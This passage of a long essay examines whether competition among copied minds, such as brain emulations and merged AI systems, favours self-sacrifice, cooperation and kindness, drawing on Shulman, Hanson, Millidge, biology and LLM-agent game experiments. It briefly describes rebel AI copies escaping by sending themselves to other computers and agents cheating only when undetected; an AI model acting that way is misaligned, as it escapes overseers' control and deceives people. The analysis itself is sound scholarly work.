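He imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For the self-concerned power, attacking would give every citizen a 90% chance of death. For the superorganisms, losing nine-tenths of their members is no worse than the deletion and replacement that go on every day, and they can use the spoils of war to build new hardware. Growing back from a tenth takes about 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks if their numbers doubled every three weeks.

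The example uses convenient numbers, and the threatened power might find something that a superorganism would mind losing, such as its archive of saved states. Still, it shows a danger of devotion within a lineage. Fear of death makes people reluctant to fight wars they probably won't survive, which helps protect their neighbours. Ordinary groups can also be loyal to their own members and hostile to outsiders, but their members usually want to live. Members of a lineage without this fear would treat one another more kindly, but the lineage would be more dangerous to its neighbours.

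### Hanson's reply

Hanson discussed the paper in the Overcoming Bias post where he described copies agreeing in advance to the terms of their lives. He reads it as arguing that evolution in general leads to superorganisms, because sharing values makes coordination easier and has little downside, and that emulations are especially suited to forming them.

Hanson questions the general argument because he doubts that a large system can share values among its parts with little effort. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that the system could install in every part, but values may not separate neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing every difference could take a lot of effort. Hanson observes that both living things and human organisations share values much more on small scales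 than on large ones. The parts of one brain have more integrated values than a family or a species, and a firm has more integrated values than a nation. Shared values don't guarantee coordination either, since two people who both want to meet can still wait at different entrances to the station.

Hanson also thinks that a lineage that used only brief copies of one central emulation would innovate less. Copies that worked at different tasks would adapt to them, and there might be no easy way to combine what they had learned in a single mind. The version that was best on average might be much worse at each task than a specialist. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

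In his view, property, contract and trade would capture most of the gains anyway. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and those who used resources more efficiently often outcompeted the rest, all without needing devotion to a group. Copies who shared values might steal less from one another, but they would still need property rights against theft and enslavement by other lineages. Once courts enforced those rights, applying them within a lineage too would cost little extra.

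In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson compares lineages with family clans. Clans served farming societies well, but industrial societies had to suppress them because they encouraged nepotism and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. He expects emulation firms and cities to be wary of clans of copies for similar reasons. One commenter objected that cooperation outside the clan makes specialisation possible, and that new technology could improve cooperation inside and outside the clan at once. Another suggested that related minds could keep the same goals while trading skills with strangers, much as clonal bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated ones. That would solve the problem of specialists if goals and skills could be separated, but Hanson doubts that they can be.

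### What survives of Shulman's case

Hanson's point about contracts removes much of the advantage that Shulman attributes to devoted copies. If whoever controls the hardware can switch a copy off after an hour, a selfish copy may do the hour's work about as well as a devoted one. Ben could agree to the same arrangement before being copied and match Cleo's price. Devotion would then save only the cost of guarding copies who wanted to escape or motivating copies who saw no reason to work.

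That saving might be small for a lawyer on a locked computer in a well-policed country. It would be much larger for soldiers, spies and officials, because nobody can easily enforce a contract against a copy who has fled abroad or seized the government. Shulman's case is strongest for such work, where a group needs to trust its members and courts can't help.

The objection about specialists is weaker, because a lineage could keep many saved states. It could train one copy in tax law and another in engineering, then start short-lived workers from each. In a note added to his post, Hanson says he expects the workers who do a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and he agrees that this could help them coordinate their values a bit better. But he sees no reason why it should lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

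I think he is right about that. The tax lawyer and the engineer might spend years in separate training. Resetting each to her own saved state would stop further drift, but it wouldn't undo the differences that had already developed. Strong devotion therefore looks most likely among near-identical copies in one line of work. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could police treaties between them and so help create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. The productivity argument alone doesn't show that any one lineage would gain that much power.

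### Bodies and insect colonies

In the seminar abstract *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compares software superorganisms to multicellular life and social insects. The comparisons are useful because biologists know a good deal about what holds such groups together.

Howe and colleagues count at least 25 independent origins of multicellular life. In most of the resulting groups, the cells can still live alone. Cells evolved to depend completely on the group, as in animals and plants, only where groups grew by cell division and so consisted of clones. As *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* also notes, groups that form when separate cells gather together have never made this transition.

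Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* normally live alone but sometimes gather into a stalk that carries spores, and the cells in the stalk leave no descendants. The cells in natural groups are nearly clones, with an average relatedness of 0.98. Even so, traits that give a cell more than its share of the spores can spread, and the species still spends part of its life as single cells. Small differences in certain genes are apparently enough to sustain conflict.

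Most animals begin life as one cell, which works much like Shulman's reset. Mutations build up as a body's cells divide, but starting the next body from a single cell makes its cells match again. If that first cell carries a mutation for uncooperative behaviour, the whole body consists of uncooperative cells and does badly against others. The reset may not be essential. For decades, laboratories have kept flatworm strains that reproduce only by splitting, and these worms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives.

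An animal's offspring, however, don't inherit changes to its muscles and skin. A lineage of workers would want to keep what its copies learned, and any drift in their values would come with it. The easiest way to keep those values fixed would be to stop learning, which would be ruinous in a competitive market.

Insects in a colony can help one another even though they are not clones. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, considers a young insect that can either help its parents raise more siblings or leave and raise offspring. If its mother has only one mate, the insect's average relatedness is 0.5 to its siblings and 0.5 to its offspring. Helping therefore spreads if it adds more siblings than the number of offspring the insect gives up.

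Conflict remains over other decisions. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that become males, and workers as a group are more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's. In some species the workers police one another, for example by removing eggs that other workers lay. A lineage whose specialists had diverged would be more like such a colony than like a body, so it might need some of the enforcement that devotion was supposed to make unnecessary.

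### Cancer and merged minds

Cancer shows how cooperation can break down even among near-perfect clones. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five kinds of cooperation in which cancer cells cheat: limiting cell division, controlled cell death, division of labour, sharing resources and maintaining the cells' surroundings. In a superorganism made of copies, the counterpart of controlled cell death would be a copy accepting its own deletion. Cancer cells in advanced tumours may start cooperating again to benefit the tumour, so rebel copies might form a faction.

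As Howe and colleagues explain, bodies have an advantage over their cancers because a cancer usually dies with its host and so has only one lifetime to adapt, while the body's defences have evolved over many generations. Cancers that pass from one animal to another, as some do in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, are exceptions and have evolved ways to avoid their hosts' defences. A rebellious emulation could similarly outlive its lineage and go on adapting if it sent a copy of itself to another computer. A superorganism would therefore need very secure hardware as well as loyal members.

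Beren Millidge applied the comparison to AI systems in a talk in December 2025. He argued that empires stop growing largely because rulers have to rely on other people. A pharaoh must send a general to conquer distant land, and the general may decide to seize the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. AI systems might also merge, for example by combining their weights (the numbers a system learns in training). Millidge thinks they could form much larger minds with highly specialised parts, as single cells once formed animals. The main threat he sees to such a mind is "mind cancer", in which some of its parts reproduce for their own benefit.

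Some merged minds would have unrelated parts, so shared descent would give those parts no reason to make sacrifices for one another. The complex cells of animals and plants are a natural precedent, since they began when one microbe engulfed another. Bourke explains that the two were unrelated but came to share a common fate, because the engulfed partner could reproduce only along with its host. Conflicts still arose, but inheriting the engulfed partner's descendants from only one parent helps keep them in check.

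If the parts of a merged mind could leave at any time, they would not share a fate in this way. Millidge suggests that such minds might behave like slime moulds, coming together for some purposes and then dispersing.

Distance would make defection harder to prevent. Light takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the next star, so a colony at the next star would have to do most of its own thinking. A mind would have little reason to send out a colony that it expected to develop different values. Millidge concludes that how quickly distant parts diverge would limit how far a mind with one set of values could spread.

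## Would competition between unrelated minds favour cooperation and empathy?

Unrelated minds would need reasons other than shared descent to treat one another well. Millidge argues, in the same talk where he warned of mind cancer, that competition would provide them. His argument relies largely on game theory, and researchers have recently begun testing parts of that theory on populations of AI agents.

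### Millidge's argument

Many people fear that competition among large numbers of minds would eventually remove every value that doesn't help a mind compete, a fear best known from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Millidge replies that human values came out of harsh competition. When resources are scarce, people who help one another can defeat those who fight alone, so feelings that hold a group together tend to spread. Affection keeps friends exchanging help. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone becoming too powerful. Societies later developed these feelings into ideas they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice.

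Other animals also show affection and play, and cooperation has evolved many times. Millidge therefore thinks that competing artificial minds might develop values we would recognise. One commenter on the talk doubted this, because evolution could have produced clever tool-users whose social instincts were nothing like ours. The objection matters less for emulations, which would start out with human instincts, though their kindness would still have to survive competition.

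Millidge also doesn't expect one ruthless type to take over. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and the Hawk–Dove game is a simple case of it.

### The conditions for cooperation

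Millidge thinks that social values evolve only under certain conditions, and copied minds would meet some of these better than others. One condition is that the minds have roughly equal power. A mind that could defeat all the others together would not need their goodwill, but one that was only stronger than any single rival still would, because the rest could unite against it. Individual emulations would be fairly equal in power, but lineages might not be. If copies of a few dozen people filled almost every kind of job, a lineage with a billion members could safely ignore most other people.

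Cooperation also requires gains to share. A lawyer and an engineer both benefit from trading their work. Ada and Ben have less to offer each other, because they sell the same contracts to the same clients. Once the hardware is full, every new copy of Ben takes a place a copy of Ada could have had.

Memory and reputation discourage cheating. Emulations could keep excellent records, but a copy that runs for an hour will never again meet anyone it cheats. Other copies in its lineage will, and a client cheated by one has reason to distrust them all, since they started with the same character. This should keep a copy honest if it cares about its lineage, but would do little to deter one that cares only about its own hour.

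Good communication helps minds reach agreements, and software minds should have plenty of it. Millidge's remaining condition is limited computing power. He regards a rule against stealing as a summary, which takes little computation to use, of the fact that theft usually turns out badly for the thief. A mind that could work out exactly when it would get away with stealing wouldn't need the rule. Emulations would reason much as people do, so at first they would need such rules about as much as we do.

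### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the value of repeated dealings with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ada drafts contracts for Omar, an unrelated accountant, and he does her accounts in return. Each can work carefully (cooperate) or skimp (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Whatever Omar does, Ada earns more in a single round by defecting, and the same is true for him. Two selfish people who meet only once will therefore both defect and earn 1 each instead of 3.

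They may do better if they could meet again. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. (The transcript of Millidge's talk has it start by not cooperating. This must be a slip, because two players who started that way would go on defecting for ever.)

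Against a tit-for-tat player, three simple strategies can expect these total earnings:

| Strategy | Expected total | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3/(1 − w) | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5 + w/(1 − w) | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 5/(1 − w²) | 6.7 | 9 | 26.3 |

When the chance of another round (w) is 1/2, defecting every other round does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself does. At 2/3 the two do equally well, and above 2/3 defecting every other round does worse. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved that if neither of the other two strategies in the table can do better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself, no strategy can. Tit-for-tat therefore resists invasion when w is at least 2/3.

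Constant defection resists invasion too. If w is 0.9 and everyone defects, each player earns 10 per partner. A lone tit-for-tat player loses the first round to every partner and earns only 9. But suppose a small cluster of tit-for-tat players have a share p of their meetings with one another. On average they earn

30p + 9(1 − p)

which is more than 10 when p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. Copying would make such clusters easy to start. Someone who plays tit-for-tat could make twenty copies of herself, who might at first deal mainly with one another.

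### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Fourteen entered the first tournament, and tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. The second tournament drew 62 entries from people who knew the result of the first, and tit-for-tat won again, beating far more elaborate rules (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*). Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a single match, but it won because it did fairly well with many partners, while programs that tried to exploit others did badly against those that retaliated.

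Axelrod then simulated further generations in which successful programs became more common. An exploitative program called Harrington at first multiplied alongside the cooperative ones, but it died out after the weak programs it exploited disappeared.

Tit-for-tat copes poorly with mistakes. If Omar skimps once by accident, Ada retaliates in the next round, he retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake. Tit-for-tat also fails to keep out unconditional cooperators. They earn exactly as much as everyone else in a population of tit-for-tat players, so their numbers can grow by chance, and any defectors who arrive later can easily exploit them.

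### Extortion and exploitative personalities

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described a subtler kind of exploitation. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run earnings. One of their extortioners ensures that its earnings above 1 per round are three times its partner's earnings above 1. It cooperates 11 times out of 13 after both players cooperated, half the time after only the partner defected, 7 times out of 26 after only the extortioner defected, and never after both defected. The partner does best by cooperating every time, even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit.

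Average earnings per round in a very long match would be:

| Player | With an unconditional cooperator | With tit-for-tat | With an extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Extortioner | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |

The success of extortion depends on who else is in the population. A rare extortioner among tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earns more than they do only if over 73% of them are unconditional cooperators. With no tit-for-tat players, extortioners spread until they make up four-ninths of the population, when they meet one another too often to spread further. By then everyone, including the extortioners, earns about 2.5 per round, down from the 3 that the original cooperators earned.

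Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that generous strategies do better than extortion in evolving populations. A generous player always keeps cooperating with a partner who cooperates, and forgives some defections. When the two fall short of full cooperation, the generous player bears more of the loss. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies could replace extortionate ones and resist being replaced, partly because two generous players each earn 3 points per round when they play together, while two extortioners each earn 1.

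Extortion can succeed in very small populations because a player who outscores one partner may have outscored most of the competition. If lineages act as units, competition among a million emulations in three tightly organised lineages might therefore favour extortion, even though it might favour generosity if the same emulations acted independently.

The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that frequency-dependent selection could also explain why some people have little guilt or empathy. Cheats do well while they are rare, because most people are trusting. As cheats become more common, people grow wary and cheating becomes less successful. Selection could then maintain a small minority of exploitative people indefinitely.

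Copying could strengthen or weaken this check on the number of swindlers. If customers could recognise every copy of a known swindler, one scandal would ruin them all. But copies that could pass as strangers could cheat trusting people much faster than a human swindler who has to keep moving from town to town.

### Cooperation between strangers

In a large economy, most people deal with strangers whom they may never meet again. Ada might still help Omar if other people will hear about it and treat her better as a result. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity and often study it with a donor game, in which one player can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b.

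*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) summarises the standard theory. A policy of giving only to people with a good record can resist free riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a recipient's record, b is the gift's value to the recipient and c is its cost to the donor. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 2, donors must know the record more than half the time. But people who give to everyone can still spread by chance, and free riders can then spread by exploiting them. Stable rules must therefore let donors refuse someone with a bad reputation without damaging their own. There are eight such rules if people judge one another simply as good or bad.

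These rules work best when everyone agrees on who is good. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Hilbe and colleagues that the eight rules can become unstable when people have private and imperfect information. If Ada refuses to help Omar because she knows he is a cheat, someone who doesn't know this may think badly of her. Emulations could reduce the problem with a shared public record of every transaction, as long as no lineage could falsify it.

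### Experiments with language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play these games and explain their strategies in words. Most experiments so far select among the strategies agents follow or the instructions people give them, while the underlying models stay the same. They are therefore better evidence about selection on memes than about selection on minds.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, twelve agents played a donor game in which recipients got twice what donors gave up. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved, and how the recipient's earlier partner had behaved before that. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

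Cooperation increased reliably only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish one. Agents based on GPT-4o became less generous over the generations.

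Punishment doesn't always support cooperation, since it can also waste everyone's resources. When donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's, the Claude agents became richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection may not have caused all these changes. Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy each time it revises an old one, whichever agents survive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a control for this kind of bias in a separate experiment. They gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty agents that differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. In the control groups, they replaced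 agents at random. Accuracy in these groups rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may have had some effect.

Their experiment didn't test cooperation, but one result bears on it. In a market that charged agents for the length of their output and did not penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Instructions to answer without showing any reasoning had spread because they made answers shorter and therefore cheaper. No agent knew the market's rules or decided to do worse. Empathy among copied minds could disappear in the same way if the kinder ones also tended to be slower or more expensive workers.

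Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into populations of 24 alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance of another round between 25% and 90%, and let high scorers multiply. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where this served them badly. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals. The researchers ran each main tournament only once, so luck may explain some of the differences.

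Later work has repeated the simulations many more times. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He then simulated populations of twelve agents, in which higher-scoring agents were more likely to reproduce, until all the agents shared one attitude. In populations that started with four agents of each kind, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral agents, which also cooperated with nearly all non-aggressive agents, narrowly came first in the other two.

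The results looked worse when eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong by accident. Aggressive agents then took over in 52 to 77% of runs. They would have done so in 67% of runs by chance alone, so selection did not strongly favour either them or the cooperative minority.

Better strategic thinking also helped the aggressive agents. When they began as the majority and nobody made mistakes, those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over in 12% of runs, rising to 59% after the model had criticised and rewritten all its strategies. The share also rose for the other three models. Some of the advantage of cooperation seems to have come from the aggressive strategies being clumsy.

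Cooperation did much worse in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 512 users. Each user told an AI assistant to be either prosocial or selfish, and tended to copy the choices of more successful users. The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the first, they could pay into a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, they harvested a resource that would run out if they took too much. The table gives the final share of prosocial users and the group's earnings, with earnings scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

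| Game | Prosocial users, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Prosocial users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that small groups did better because some happened to contain only prosocial agents, who then earned a lot and attracted imitators. If half of all users are prosocial, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely prosocial, while a group of 64 has a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion.

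The agents were also anonymous and could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In a two-player game, Ada can punish Omar by refusing to cooperate with him, but in an anonymous group of 64, doing so would also hurt the other 62. The contrast with the two-player experiments supports Millidge's view that cooperation depends on memory and reputation. It also suggests that competition could destroy cooperation where these are missing.

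These experiments are not direct evidence about emulations, because language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about these games, and their makers train them to be helpful. But the experiments can show that the outcome of selection changes greatly with the starting population, the size of the groups and the quality of information about others.

### Cooperation without empathy

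The experiments measure whether agents cooperate, not whether they care about one another. A mind might cooperate because it sympathises with its partner or because it has calculated that cheating wouldn't benefit it. The two would behave alike as long as they expected others to find out about cheating.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found signs of such calculation in language models, although their experiment had no selection. They told agents to maximise their own long-term gain in a donor game where no pair could meet twice. If nobody else can learn what a donor did, a selfish donor should give nothing. Cooperation increased when recipients could send public messages about donors, and the agents gradually shut out others that persistently refused to give. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning tended to cooperate when reputation made it worthwhile and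 to stop when it didn't. Some ordinary chat models gave even when they had nothing to gain. GPT-4o Mini, for example, cooperated 36% of the time without these messages.

Even rare opportunities to cheat safely could favour the calculating mind. Suppose Omar is honest out of sympathy and earns 3 from every deal. A calculating rival behaves the same way except in one deal in a hundred, when he can cheat undetected and earn 5. The rival averages 3.02, about 0.67% more than Omar. If copies multiply in proportion to earnings, the rival's lineage would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 690 rounds of copying, or less than two years at one round a day.

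But looking for safe opportunities to cheat takes resources, and if it used up more than two-thirds of one per cent of the rival's income, Omar's lineage would grow faster. Millidge's condition about computing power matters here because sympathy makes a mind reliably honest with little calculation. It loses this advantage as calculation takes fewer resources or opportunities to cheat become more valuable.

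Sympathy could also be an advantage if others could detect it. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt and love make people attractive partners by restraining them from cheating even when it would be safe. Someone looking for a partner would trust a person whose sympathy they knew was genuine with work that nobody could check, and would not offer it to a calculating rival. Emulations might prove their sincerity better than humans can, by letting a trusted examiner test copies of them in staged situations. However, the examiner might also certify a mind that felt nothing but followed a fixed rule never to cheat, and trading partners would have no reason to prefer sympathy to such a rule.

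A commenter on Millidge's talk argued that the difference matters because people quickly drop habits that stop being useful, so someone who cooperates out of habit or calculation will turn on an ally when circumstances change. Real friendship is a basic drive, so it can outlast its usefulness. That is better for the friend, but competition might remove friendship for the same reason. Even if sympathy survived among trading partners, it might not extend to minds with nothing to trade.

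### What our own origins can tell us

Millidge's best evidence is that competition has already produced creatures with friendship and a sense of justice. But Bostrom's first objection to the Panglossian view also applies here. If intelligent life can't arise without cooperation, everyone who asks how competition usually turns out lives on a planet where it produced cooperation, however rare such planets are. So we can't infer from our own case whether they are rare.

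The argument is strongest for traits that a species needs before it can ask the question. Scientists depend on language and on knowledge that earlier generations passed down, and it seems unlikely that either could develop without a lot of cooperation. It is less clear that scientists need empathy. If a species of calculating traders without empathy could also produce scientists, our own empathy is at least some evidence that competition can favour it.

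Bostrom says that overcoming the selection effect would require a much more careful examination of our evolutionary history, which he doesn't attempt. One could look at species outside our own line of descent, since we would probably be here whether or not they cooperated. Ants and bees evolved elaborate cooperation separately from us, and so did many of the groups that became multicellular. Their success is better evidence for Millidge's view than ours is, but it mainly supports the claim that competition often favours cooperation, because an ant colony can divide its labour and defend its nest without any sign that one ant sympathises with another.

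## Would kindness extend to those who cannot repay it?

Once the price of a contract falls to $95.24, Ben's copies can undercut Ada on anything she could sell. Omar the accountant may have treated her well for years because he wanted her work, or because her complaints could have lost him clients. Both reasons weaken when she goes out of business. Repeated exchange gives minds a reason to treat useful partners well, but no reason to treat anyone else well. A future full of honest trade could therefore be far from humane if many minds were in Ada's position.

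Biological humans would probably be unable to repay kindness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive in almost every job. Saved states in an archive can't do anything for anyone until somebody runs them. Other minds would be useful but still unable to bargain, because exchange protects a mind only if it has something it can withhold. If a copy went on strike, her owner could delete her and start another from a state saved before she had any complaint.

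### Rules that spill over

People are often kind even when they gain nothing by it. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money, and that person decides how much to share with a stranger who can't refuse, retaliate or repay. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of these experiments found that people gave away about 28% on average. Millidge's view of moral rules as labour-saving summaries may explain this kindness, since people who follow a rule against stealing will spare some victims who could not have retaliated.

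How far a general rule of kindness protects powerless minds depends on how much effort the rule saves. Suppose one encounter in fifty is with a powerless mind, and exploiting that mind would yield a gain of 2. Sparing all such minds then forgoes an average of 0.04 per encounter. If identifying them takes effort worth 0.1 per encounter, the general rule is the better policy. But if half of all encounters were with powerless minds, sparing them would forgo 1 per encounter, and a lineage that identified and exploited them would do much better. Kindness that rests only on the convenience of a simple rule is therefore least secure when powerless minds are common.

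Some kinds of powerlessness would also be easy to spot. Telling a biological human from an emulation running a thousand times faster would take little calculation. Selection might then replace the general rule with a narrower one that is nearly as simple, such as "don't steal from anyone who can hire a lawyer".

People already sometimes refuse to share with those who cannot repay them. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had participants earn money before choosing how much to give away, and hid their choices even from the experimenters. About 95% gave nothing. Emulations would also mostly be spending money they had earned, though not always in secret.

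A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the written version of Millidge's talk, argues that a sufficiently strategic AI wouldn't need drives such as curiosity, play or anger, because it could work out when to act as if it had them. Such an AI would have no habits of kindness to extend to those who cannot repay it.

At a July 2025 workshop on civilisation after human-level AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that future beings may differ enormously in intelligence and power. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he proposed that they aim for "healthy asymmetric" relationships like those between parents and children. Parents care for children who may never repay them, but this care evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and Hanson expects emulations to raise very few children. The first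 emulations would still have the instinct, which people already extend to pets and adopted children. It could survive many rounds of copying if it used few resources, or if minds who had it were better at other, profitable work.

### Generosity as evidence of character

Robert Frank's theory of commitment gives kindness a more direct advantage, because it can help honest people find one another. His model has honest people, cheats and a cost of telling them apart. With the payoffs from Ada and Omar's prisoner's dilemma, an honest mind that pays k to check its partners, and so works only with honest ones, earns 3 − k. An honest mind that trusts everybody earns 3h on average, where h is the honest share of the population. Checking is worthwhile as long as

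h < 1 − k/3

While honest minds check, cheats can work only with other cheats and get a payoff of 1, so honesty spreads. Once the share of honest minds rises above the threshold, honest minds stop checking and cheats do better than them. The population therefore settles near the threshold, with 90% honest if a check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.3 and 99% if it lowers it by 0.03.

Kindness to the powerless could serve as one of these checks. Frank discusses people who tip at a restaurant they will never visit again. A calculating person has no reason to do so, so the tip is good evidence of character if a potential partner happens to see it. A tip left to impress the partner is weaker evidence, since a cheat would leave one too.

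Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber offer a related theory in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), arguing that human morality evolved as people competed for partners. People who demanded too much lost partners to those who asked for less, and people who offered too much were exploited, so the best policy was to share costs and benefits impartially. Being fair was also a safer way to look fair than pretending, because a pretender might be found out.

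This theory explains fairness better than it explains charity. In the experiments that Baumard and his colleagues review, people take account of effort and talent when they divide money. By that standard, if Ada contributes nothing to a project, her fair share may be nothing. The theory also assumes that people can leave a bad partner for a better one, which a copy on somebody else's locked computer can't do.

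Both theories become less encouraging if minds can inspect one another, because inspection could prove what generosity proves for less money. Suppose Omar gives 1% of his income to obsolete lineages, and his reputation for generosity brings him 2% more business, so he comes out ahead. Then suppose a rival can win the same extra business by letting an examiner test copies of him, at a cost of 0.1% of his income. The rival keeps 99.9% of his earnings and Omar keeps 99%. If copies multiply in proportion to what they keep, the rival's lineage would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 510 rounds.

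The outcome would differ if clients wanted kindness itself. A client who feared she might one day be in Ada's position could prefer an accountant who would stand by her then, and could ask the examiner to test for that. Selection would favour concern for the powerless as long as enough paying clients expected to need it.

Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on such incentives. He grants that they might produce some niceness, but says that people aren't nice to the weak. This is too general, since many people are, but it is a fair warning about niceness that exists only because it benefits the person being nice.

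### Kindness at home and hostility abroad

Altruism might evolve together with cruelty to outsiders. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles tested this idea in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), using a mathematical model and computer simulations meant to resemble conditions among early humans. The simulated people lived in small groups and inherited two traits. Altruists helped everyone in their group at a loss to themselves, and non-altruists did not. Parochial people were hostile to outsiders, so they gave up the gains that tolerant people could make from peaceful dealings with other groups.

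The two traits combined to make four types, and only parochial altruists fought in wars. Fighting was risky for them, but the group with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' offspring replaced some of the losing group. People who did well had more children, and some moved between groups.

Altruism and parochialism usually could not survive without each other. Tolerant altruists made sacrifices to help their neighbours but did nothing to win wars. Parochial non-altruists lost the benefits of trade and didn't fight either. Together, the two traits could spread when the people who had both won wars. The simulated populations spent most of their time with either many parochial altruists and frequent war, or many tolerant non-altruists and peaceful trade, and occasionally switched between the two.

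Neither condition is very humane. People in the first make sacrifices for their neighbours but kill strangers, while people in the second trade peacefully with strangers but make sacrifices for nobody. Tolerance combined with altruism would help powerless outsiders, but that combination did badly.

The result depends on the assumption that wars are common and that only people who are both altruistic and hostile fight them. An emulation state might use automated weapons, or soldiers who feel no hostility and don't mind deletion, as in Shulman's example. It might also have no wars, but peace alone would not bring kindness, because in the model only war offsets the disadvantage of being altruistic.

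In this set-up, an altruist's help reaches every member of the group, including those who never contribute. A powerless mind could therefore do quite well if the altruists counted it as a member.

### Groups that attract members

Millidge thinks competition might push groups to admit more kinds of people. He says liberalism is a value that can "snowball" because it lets people live as they like within broad limits, so people who disagree about much else can join and work together. Liberal societies can therefore grow large, and he says they outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He expects something similar if minds can merge. Many minds might join a larger one whose values they could broadly accept, while few would join one devoted to making paperclips.

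This record doesn't settle much about how the powerless would be treated. Britain and the United States grew in that period partly through slavery and colonial conquest, so their liberalism long coexisted with terrible treatment of people who had no say in it. Carlsmith adds that a century or so of success for liberal arrangements is a small sample of the possible political strategies. Some less congenial strategy might be more competitive.

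A group also has the most reason to please those whose membership benefits it. Millidge mentions a formal scheme in which merging minds pursue a weighted combination of their goals, and more powerful minds get more weight. Suppose Omar has a weight of 0.7, Ben 0.3 and Ada 0. If a tenth of what Omar cares about is Ada's welfare, her welfare gets a weight of 0.07 through him. If neither man cares about her, the merged mind will ignore her, and both men will consider the terms fair.

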